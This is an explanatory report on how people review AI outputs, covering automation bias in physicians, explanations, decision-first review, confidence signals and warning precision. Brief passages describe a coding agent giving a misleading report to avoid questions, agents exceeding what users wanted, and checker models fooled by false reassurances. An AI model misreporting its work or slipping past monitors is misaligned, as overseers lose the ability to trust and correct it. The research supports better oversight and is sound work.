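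Adding reviewers may not help much. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. They received no feedback during this part but knew the proportion, so expecting few cancerous cells may have been enough to cause the misses. A majority vote of seven students missed even more. If each person is more likely than not to miss a target, most of a group will probably miss it too. Letting any one reviewer stop an output would catch more errors but also stop more good outputs.

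Most of this research concerns images, so the size of the effect is uncertain for other tasks, such as judging whether a diagnosis or a paragraph is sound.

### Wrong advice from any source

One might expect training in how AI fails to protect people from these effects. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

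Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o along with their usual references. For 22 physicians, the recommendations were unaltered. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Most of the points depended on the leading diagnosis, with 18 for the most accurate one and 9 for a reasonable alternative. Participants also earned points for other plausible diagnoses, for findings for and against each, and for sensible next steps.

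| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six cases. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points implies an average loss of about 23 points in those cases. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not eliminate the harm, but it can't show whether training reduced it, because it included no untrained physicians. A follow-up trial with 72 physicians, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using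 Behavioral Nudges*, tested an added prompt to scrutinize the advice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A colleague's mistaken note may also mislead a doctor, and nobody would call that automation bias. The trial can't test this objection because both groups received advice from the same AI. Its comparison also combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of the help that right advice would have given.

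Two more groups would show whether the AI label or the wrong information caused the harm. One would receive the same wrong text, attributed to an experienced colleague, and the other would receive no advice. If physicians did worse with "ChatGPT" than with "a colleague", the AI label would explain the difference. If they did equally badly with both, and worse than physicians without advice, the wrong information would be enough to explain the harm.

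*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether physicians treat advice differently when they think it comes from an AI. In the experiment, 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but half of the participants saw it labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice greatly reduced accuracy in both groups, and the label made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as often. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis both times the advice was wrong.

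These results support the objection but do not settle it. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up in which all the advice was correct, found that physicians were more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from AI. The label may therefore matter only in some settings.

For a hospital, whether advice comes from a colleague or an AI system may matter less than when and how often it comes. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors typically ask a colleague for advice after reviewing a case themselves. An AI system can offer an answer on every case before the doctor has looked at it. Even if wrong advice does the same harm from either source, the AI system has many more opportunities to give it.

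### When the AI gets worse

A reviewer may also need to notice that a system has stopped working. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 48 participants, whom it describes as physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had set its recommendations by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong.

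Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means that participants rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations and accepted 42%.

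After the experiment, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% said they had noticed.

Half of the participants followed a decision-first procedure, in which they classified each sound and rated their confidence before seeing the recommendation, and could then revise their answer. This did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the decision-first group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for participants who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, that gap may not hold up in a larger study, but it contradicts the researchers' prediction.

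The decision-first group also provides the best clue to the cause. Its members' unaided accuracy stayed roughly constant across the four blocks, so they could still hear the difference, but many gave up a correct answer after seeing a wrong recommendation. Neither inattention nor anchoring explains this well, because these participants had already listened to the sound and committed to a judgment.

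Their loss of confidence in themselves is a better explanation. These participants grew less sure of the answers they gave before seeing each recommendation, although those answers were no worse. This drop was detectable by the third block, while a drop in trust in the AI was detectable only by the fourth. Confidence did not necessarily fall further than trust, however. Across both groups, confidence after seeing the AI's answer fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and trust fell from 3.40 to 3.03. The researchers call their interpretation of this pattern tentative.

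Doubting oneself can be reasonable in a single case. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 22% of recordings, and the AI will be wrong in one of every seven disagreements, so she should usually defer to it. But if the AI gets every recording wrong, she will disagree with it on 80% of them. That rise in disagreements would alert her to the failure, but it is hard to see one case at a time. Software that records her judgment before showing her the AI's could count the disagreements for her.

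The experiment has several limits. Of the participants, 37.5% were final-year medical students and only about 23% were experienced physicians, although experience did not change the results. Participants worked on a single task in a quiet room, without a patient to examine or other clinical information. The AI deteriorated quickly and always in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results. The mismatched displays appeared only in the last block, so the experiment cannot separate their effect on the final drop from that of the wrong advice. In a hospital, a fault might be subtler or come and go, and long use of a good system might erode the skill that kept these participants' unaided answers steady.

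### Evidence that contradicts the AI

Participants in the heart-sound experiment never learned which answers were right. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, found that physicians struggled to use feedback even when they received it. In two online experiments, physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug was no more effective for one group than for the other.

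| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct answer, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

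In both experiments, physicians treated "highly sensitive" patients more often and concluded that the drug worked better for them. In the second experiment, physicians also judged a useless drug to be moderately effective.

Reviewers who mostly follow an AI's advice can create results that seem to confirm it. At the treatment rates in Experiment 1, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. The difference arises only because physicians who followed the labels gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, but it seems to show that the AI was right. To discover the error, a physician would have to compare the two groups separately for treated and untreated patients, or go against the labels for a while.

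This is only part of the explanation. In Experiment 2, physicians had a fair comparison because they treated about 11 of the "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated, but they still rated the useless drug at 47. Vinas and colleagues attribute the rating to a known tendency to believe that a treatment causes recovery when both are common.

The physicians may also have had good reasons to defer. They knew nothing about the disease, and their profession trains them to follow tested classifications unless they have strong grounds not to. Nobody told them whether the AI had been validated, and many may have assumed that it had. Vinas and colleagues accept that their experiments can't fully separate bias from sensible deference, but they argue that deference might justify following the labels but not the wrong beliefs about the drug, since the recovery rates were on the screen. The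 physicians' views of this AI's reliability and of AI in general did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug. The researchers had seen the same pattern among members of the public, which suggests that medical expertise offered little protection in this artificial task.

### Why better models can be harder to review

A better model makes fewer errors, so a reviewer has less reason to reject any given output. Reviewer B from the earlier example has a d′ of 1.53, and for her a missed error is 20 times as bad as a spoiled output. The table shows her best possible results when 10% of outputs are wrong and when 1% are.

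| Per 1,000 outputs | 100 errors | 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Best catch rate | 90% | 39% |
| Errors that get through | about 10 | about 6 |
| Right outputs spoiled | about 362 | about 35 |
| Cost with review | about 560 | about 157 |
| Cost if she accepts everything | 2,000 | 200 |

The better model makes a tenth as many errors, but the number that get past the reviewer falls by only about 40%. She is as skilled as before and is not biased. She misses a larger share because errors are now so rare that a lower threshold for flagging them would spoil too many good outputs. The organization is still better off, since total harm falls from 560 to 157 units. But review now prevents only about 43 units of harm instead of 1,440, before subtracting the reviewer's time.

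In Lijo's model of checking, as long as checking is still worthwhile, a well-calibrated reviewer responds to a better AI by checking less. The work gets faster, but errors get through at the same rate as before. Accuracy improves only once errors are so rare that the reviewer should stop checking altogether.

Rare errors would be less of a problem if reviewers could predict where they will occur, but *Humanity's First Exam* suggests that this is hard. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four close variants, such as counting the objects in slightly different pictures. Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model answered a question correctly on a single try, and estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, for 16 correct answers in total. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the stricter test.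 Small gaps between models also widened, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailing OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 on the stricter test.

Some of this gap arises because 16 correct answers are harder to achieve than one. When one of the top 12 models failed anywhere in a family, it usually failed on only one of the four variants and answered the other three correctly on every try. Failing one variant was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. A reviewer who has verified three similar outputs has therefore learned little about whether the fourth is safe to accept. Lee and See's advice to match trust to particular functions is hard to follow when a model can count the objects in one picture and fail on the next.

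In about 40% of the examined failures, the answer was also close to right, either off by one or wrong in a single element. In others, the model gave the textbook solution to a familiar riddle even though the key detail had changed. A hurried reader could easily accept either kind of answer. A second AI might not expose the error either, since different models tended to fail on the same variant.

The benchmark includes only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, and the models had to answer without tools such as web search or code. It therefore does not measure error rates in ordinary work. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the results may apply less to text.

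The same focus on images gives reviewers an advantage. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, people were most accurate on visual questions and least accurate on logic and arithmetic, while the models showed the opposite pattern. Many of the remaining errors may therefore be ones that a person can see if she looks. She will still miss some, since people working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8% of the original questions, one from each family.

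## Presenting recommendations so that they get checked

The design of the screen partly determines whether a reviewer looks for errors. Designers decide how long a check takes, what appears next to a recommendation, when the recommendation appears and how certain it looks. They can test each choice by comparing the share of deliberately planted errors that reviewers catch before and after a change.

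### Making a check cheaper than the task

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that over-reliance is often a choice about effort. People who receive an AI recommendation can accept it, verify it or do the task themselves. They are more likely to verify it if that takes much less effort than doing the task, and if a right answer is worth something to them. In many earlier experiments, verifying saved almost no effort. For example, when people answered questions about a passage, reading the AI's argument for its answer took about as much effort as reading the passage.

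Suppose a clinician receives AI-drafted summaries of patients' records. Writing a summary herself takes 20 minutes. Checking a draft takes 12 minutes, because she has to search the record, and it catches 80% of errors. An error that gets through costs 300 minutes later. To keep the sums simple, assume that repairs take no time and that she makes no errors of her own. If a share q of the drafts contain an error, the expected cost in minutes is:

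- accepting the draft: 300q
- checking it: 12 + 60q
- writing it herself: 20

Checking a draft is better than accepting it unchecked when more than 5% of drafts contain an error, and better than writing from scratch when fewer than about 13% do. If the software links each statement to the relevant line of the record, so that a check takes 3 minutes, checking is the best option at any error rate between 1.25% and about 28%.

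| Share of drafts with an error | Accept | Check in 12 minutes | Check in 3 minutes | Write it herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 13.2 | 4.2 | 20 |
| 10% | 30 | 18 | 9 | 20 |
| 20% | 60 | 24 | 15 | 20 |

At an error rate of 2%, the slow check takes 12 minutes and avoids an expected loss of 4.8 minutes, so a clinician who skips it is behaving sensibly. The links would change this calculation, but a reminder to be careful would not.

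Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their reasoning on 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed path highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where solving the maze takes a long time but tracing the path does not. It made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") were laborious to follow and worked no better than giving no explanation.

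In another version, the path changed color where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. The group was small, and the case was unusually easy because software that can detect an illegal step could also reject the answer. In ordinary work, software might detect that a figure in a draft doesn't appear in the source, but a person would still have to judge whether this matters.

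Over-reliance also fell when Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents. Time pressure probably increases over-reliance, because reviewers have less time to spare for checking. In an online experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathology experts relied more on AI advice when they were short of time.

Mazes are artificial, and the participants were paid online workers, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a hospital. Designers can still apply the reasoning, starting by comparing how long a check takes with how long the task takes unaided. If the two times are close, it may be better to let people do the task themselves or to accept the errors openly. Designers also need to watch the catch rate after they speed up a check. The 3-minute check in the example is better only because it catches as many errors as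 the slow one. If reviewers become faster but miss more seeded errors, they are probably glancing at the links instead of reading the linked material.

### Explanations that expose an error

An explanation can help a reviewer spot a wrong answer, but it can also make that answer more convincing. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied 1,626 people who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other. Everyone who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words or a written argument.

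On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer were right 88%. The explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly canceled out. The logic questions showed the same pattern. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. People working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, so participants may have learned to distrust it.

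Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI's low-confidence recommendations less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer who becomes suspicious still has to find the right answer, and seeing a case for each option may not help her.

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictitious model. They varied whether each answer was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources.

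| What came with the answer | Participants who gave the same answer when it was right | Participants who gave the same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without sources or explanations, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding only sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. Adding only explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6 points. If accepting a wrong answer does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as in the earlier example of Reviewer B, the explanation does more good than harm only when fewer than about 11% of answers are wrong.

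Some of Theta's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted themselves. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes but put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions produced contradictions, and the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the questions themselves may account for part of the difference.

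Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide only as far as it lets her verify the AI's answer, which fits most of these results. Whether the explanation faithfully describes how the AI reached that answer doesn't matter much. For example, a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction shows a judge what the AI weighed, but not whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tests of explanations. In 21 of them, people with the AI did not outperform both the AI alone and people alone. In three, they did, but they also did so when the AI gave no explanation. The other five were clear successes, and in all five the explanation allowed people to check the answer. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were known, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

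Fok and Weld accept an awkward consequence of the rule, which is that most decisions have no answer that anyone can quickly verify. Even in a maze, where a valid path proves that a way out exists, an invalid path doesn't prove that there is none.

Reviewers' opinions are a poor way to choose between explanations. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 22 clinicians diagnosed lung conditions with explanations in four formats. They trusted and preferred highlighted text most, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Average accuracy was above 95% even with the less reliable AI, so there was little room for the format to improve it. *VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could over-trust wrong outputs that came with helpful-looking visualizations.

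A hospital could therefore keep explanations that reviewers can use to check the answer, such as a dose calculation shown with its inputs. For any other explanation, it could test whether reviewers accept seeded errors more often when the explanation is shown. If they do, the explanation is harmful, even if reviewers like it.

### Asking for a judgment first

*Cognitive forcing* procedures interrupt quick, habitual decisions and make a person think the case through. One kind is *decision-first review*, in which the reviewer commits to a judgment before seeing the AI's.

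The best-known evidence comes from *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), in which 199 online workers saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Two designs showed its suggestion and explanation immediately. Three others used cognitive forcing: participants decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

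| When the AI was wrong | Followed its choice of ingredient | Found the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but people who saw a wrong suggestion still did much worse than those who hadn't seen it. Across all questions, whether the suggestion was right or wrong, accuracy in finding the ingredient was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). This implies that forcing also led people to reject some right suggestions. It would therefore be most useful where missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

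Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that let staff choose the design might well get the least effective one. However, the average differences in liking and trust between the two kinds of design were small and not statistically significant. The forcing designs also had a larger benefit for people who enjoy mental effort.

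By contrast, decision-first review did not help in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments differed in several ways.

Buçinca and colleagues pooled three forcing designs and found no significant differences among them, so their result is not specific to deciding first. Their participants could also check the AI's answer against the ingredients it listed, and its errors came from missing the one highest in carbohydrates. Someone who had already noticed rice in the meal could see that it was not on the list. Schlicker's physicians saw only "normal" or "abnormal", with no reasons. When they disagreed with the AI, they had little to go on except their own confidence, which was falling. The AI's reliability also stayed at 75% in the meal experiment but fell sharply in Schlicker's.

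A first judgment may help when the reviewer can then compare it with evidence, but no experiment has tested these differences one at a time.

 An experiment could test this by giving reasons to half of a decision-first group and bare verdicts to the other half.

Reviewers who decide before seeing an AI's advice can still be swayed when it is wrong. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images before and after seeing an AI's verdict and a heatmap of where it had found signs of disease. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8, or by 9.6 among students. If all mistakes counted equally, the feedback would be worth showing to the whole group if the AI was right more than about a quarter of the time, and to students if it was right more than about 42% of the time.

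Decision-first review suits cases where an error would be serious and the reviewer can reach her own judgment in reasonable time. Writing her own full version of a long AI-drafted report would cancel the time saved by using AI, but she could note the two or three findings she expects before reading it. Designers can also make better use of the first judgment than these experiments did. When the reviewer's first judgment conflicts with the AI's, the software could send the case to a second person instead of letting her quietly change her answer.

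The procedure has stopped working if reviewers rush their first judgments, for instance if they take only a few seconds and are much less accurate than when they work unaided. It is also failing if reviewers first give the right answer on seeded errors and then switch to the AI's wrong one.

### Signals of confidence

Reviewers can use a confidence signal to decide which outputs to check most closely. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a traffic light for each case. Each rating was the average of ratings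 by three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be much smaller, since the interval extends almost to zero. The reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. If the signals helped only in the three faulty cases, the gain in those cases was about 15 points.

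The physicians received both signals together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The benchmark figure seems the less likely cause, because it was the same for every case and couldn't help the physicians identify which three recommendations were wrong. Schlicker's physicians had also heard a high accuracy figure, and the researchers suspect that it made them doubt themselves instead of the AI. The traffic light in effect gave physicians second opinions from three more AI systems, so the improvement may have come from better evidence as much as from greater care.

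The light was also unusually useful because half of the recommendations were wrong. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If half of the outputs are wrong, eight of every nine red lights are correct. If only 2% are wrong, 1,000 outputs produce 16 correct red lights and 98 false ones, and four wrong outputs get a green light. Reviewers may then learn to ignore red lights, and they have little reason to check outputs marked green.

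A high confidence score on a wrong output is worse than no score if it persuades a reviewer to skip a check she would otherwise have made. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they used the AI's confidence, 27% described a cutoff, such as accepting anything above 85%. They would accept an error above the cutoff without checking it.

Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 outputs are wrong, each of three models misses 30 of them, and the light turns green only when all three approve. If the models err independently, about three wrong outputs get a green light. If 20 of the outputs each model misses are the same for all three, about 20 do, although each model is as accurate as before. Kelly and colleagues found that different models tended to fail on the same variant of a question, which suggests that shared errors are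 a practical concern. The reviewer can't tell from a green light whether the models agree for good reasons or share a mistake.

A model that checks another system's work may also accept that system's reassurances too easily. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to find security flaws in code and gave them notes from an automated code analyzer. Notes falsely stating that a safety check was present lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes falsely stating that a check was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, partly because the models searched for the supposedly missing check and found it.

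Telling the models to be skeptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note against the code in a separate step, then showing the model which notes had failed, raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant. The experiment tested models rather than people, but it suggests that a checking model should examine the source before it sees the first model's reassurances.

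Checks that don't use a language model can also help, such as looking up a dose in a table of maximum doses or repeating a calculation with ordinary code. The display could then state what the signal is based on, such as "Dose matches the hospital's table", because reviewers can't assess a green circle alone. To find out whether reviewers are relying on the signal instead of checking, testers can place some deliberate errors under green lights. If reviewers catch far fewer of these than of errors shown without any light, the signal is causing over-reliance.

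### Evidence the AI did not write

Suppose the AI that wrongly proposed pneumonia in the earlier example had also explained its reasons. A doctor who compared the diagnosis with the explanation would find that they agree, because the AI produced both without the blood result. She would need the patient's record to find the error.

In an example from Lumbroso, two coding agents each report that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One report is true, and the other is a gloss that serves to avoid questions. The wording is identical, so a reviewer has to look at the changes and the reason for them. A reason such as "the older version still used a part of the system that we removed" is useful because the reviewer can check it, and because it would have been different if the older version had been the right one to keep. An agent can also invent a reason,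 but checking it can expose the invention. Lumbroso also describes a rule that every report of completed work must name what the agent did not verify, which gives the reviewer a place to start.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares three ways to help people verify an AI's answers about a document. Participants received the whole document, passages retrieved from it by keyword search, or an explanation written by a language model. People worked faster with the passages or the explanations than with the whole document. But the explanations also led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages were a good compromise for simple checks, while the whole document may support higher accuracy on complex ones.

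A reviewer can often catch a false statement by reading one passage, but to catch an omission she has to know what else the source contains, and a link to the passage that the AI used won't help her with that. For a patient summary, designers could link every statement to the record and list recent results that the summary doesn't mention. Ordinary software should compile that list, since a model that overlooked a result once may overlook it again.

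Even good sources help only if people use them. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively, and 11% said they never do. Actual behavior may differ from such self-reports. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the model was wrong, participants who opened a source were still usually wrong, answering correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

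Some participants also treated the mere presence of links as a sign that an answer was credible. This is risky because language models sometimes cite sources that don't support their statements or don't exist. Software can confirm that a cited document exists and contains the quoted words, but a person may still have to judge whether those words support the conclusion.

Kim and colleagues suggest placing sources above the explanation so that people see them first. A designer could also show the relevant passage next to each statement, so that reviewers don't have to open a link. Testers would then learn less from logs of opened links about who is checking, and would have to rely on seeded errors. The seeded errors should include both false statements and omissions, because reviewers who catch the false statements but miss the omissions are probably reading only the passages the software shows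 them.

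## Setting warnings so that people keep answering them

A reviewer who can't check every output can limit her checks to those with warnings. This works only if she keeps taking warnings seriously, which depends largely on their *precision*, the share of warnings that are correct. Precision can be very low even when the warning software seldom errs.

### Why most warnings can be false

Precision depends on the base rate b, the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. True warnings come from the harmful outputs that the software doesn't miss, and false warnings come from the harmless outputs that it flags:

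precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, and 50 of them are harmful. The table compares a sensitive setting, which misses few harmful outputs, with a strict one, which raises few false alarms.

| Per 10,000 outputs, 50 of them harmful | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| False-alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
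| True warnings | 46.7 | 41.5 |
| False warnings | 845.8 | 39.8 |
| All warnings | about 892 | about 81 |
| Precision | 5% | 51% |

The sensitive setting correctly classifies more than 90% of harmful outputs and more than 90% of harmless ones, yet 19 of every 20 warnings are false. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones 199 to 1, so even a small error rate on the harmless outputs produces far more false warnings than correct ones. Catching every harmful output would raise precision only from 5.2% to 5.6%.

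The same software can be far more or less precise at a hospital where harmful outputs are more or less common. With 500 harmful outputs in 10,000, precision would be 37% at the sensitive setting and 92% at the strict one. With only five, it would be about 0.5% and 9%. A hospital therefore needs to know its own base rate, as well as the vendor's error rates, to estimate how many of its warnings will be true. Getty, Swets and colleagues similarly noted in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (1995) that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

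The error rates in the example come from figures that Anthropic published in March 2026 for a classifier that decides which of its coding agent's actions to block. The company measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions and misses on a separate set of only 52 actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate at the strict setting could plausibly be between 9% and 30%, but precision would stay between 47% and 53% across that range. The example borrows only the error rates. Its base rate of 50 in 10,000 is invented, and the real classifier normally returns its objection to the agent instead of warning a person.

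The two settings also differ in more than their threshold. In Anthropic's design, a fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer, leaning toward blocking. A second stage then rechecks whatever the first flagged, using written reasoning. In the example, the second stage would clear about 811 of the 892 warnings, and only about five of those 811 would be for harmful outputs. If the signs of harm follow the bell curves of signal detection theory, raising the first stage's threshold enough to reach the same false-alarm rate would have raised the miss rate to about 41%. A slower second check can therefore be a much better way to cut false alarms than a higher threshold.

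### How often people answer

People tend to answer unreliable warnings less often. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which 138 students worked on a demanding task while alarms went off. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students answered roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true, which psychologists call *probability matching*. The other 10% answered all of the alarms or none.

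If reviewers matched in this way, they would answer about 5% of the warnings at the sensitive setting and stop about two of the 50 harmful outputs. At the strict setting, they would answer about half of the warnings and stop about 21. The strict setting misses more than twice as many harmful outputs, but reviewers would stop nearly nine times as many.

This calculation assumes that reviewers can't tell true warnings from false ones, and that they stop the harmful output whenever they answer a true warning. Its result also depends heavily on how often they answer, as the next table shows.

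| How reviewers respond | Harmful outputs stopped, sensitive setting | Harmful outputs stopped, strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| As often as warnings are true | 2.4 | 21.2 |
| To 16% of warnings (sensitive) and 51% (strict) | 7.5 | 21.2 |
| To half of the warnings at either setting | 23.4 | 20.8 |
| To all warnings if most are true, otherwise to none | 0 | 41.5 |
| To every warning | 46.7 | 41.5 |

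The sensitive setting stops more harmful outputs than the strict one only if reviewers answer its warnings at least 89% as often. That response rate is hard to achieve when the sensitive setting's warnings are true only a tenth as often.

The 16% in the table comes from the experiments in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014). Students did arithmetic for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked the quality of passing containers. The system's error rates stayed the same, but the researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. In the second half of the session, they answered about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and nearly all when 70% or more were true.

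The averages looked like probability matching, at least in the groups where half of the alarms or fewer were true, but most individuals did something else. Of the 35 students in those groups, 16 ignored more than nine alarms in ten, three answered nearly all of them, and the other 16 fell in between. These results conflict with the pattern Bliss and colleagues reported. If hospital reviewers behaved the same way, whether anyone stopped a harmful output would depend a good deal on who was on duty.

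Students who ignored the alarms behaved sensibly, because the experiment penalized both kinds of mistake equally. If 30% of alarms are true and nobody can tell which ones, ignoring them all is right 70% of the time, while matching that rate by responding to 30% of them is right only 58% of the time. Ignoring them also left more time for the arithmetic. A hospital that considers a missed harm much worse than a false alarm would want its staff to respond more often, but they may still act as the students did if the burden of each interruption falls on them.

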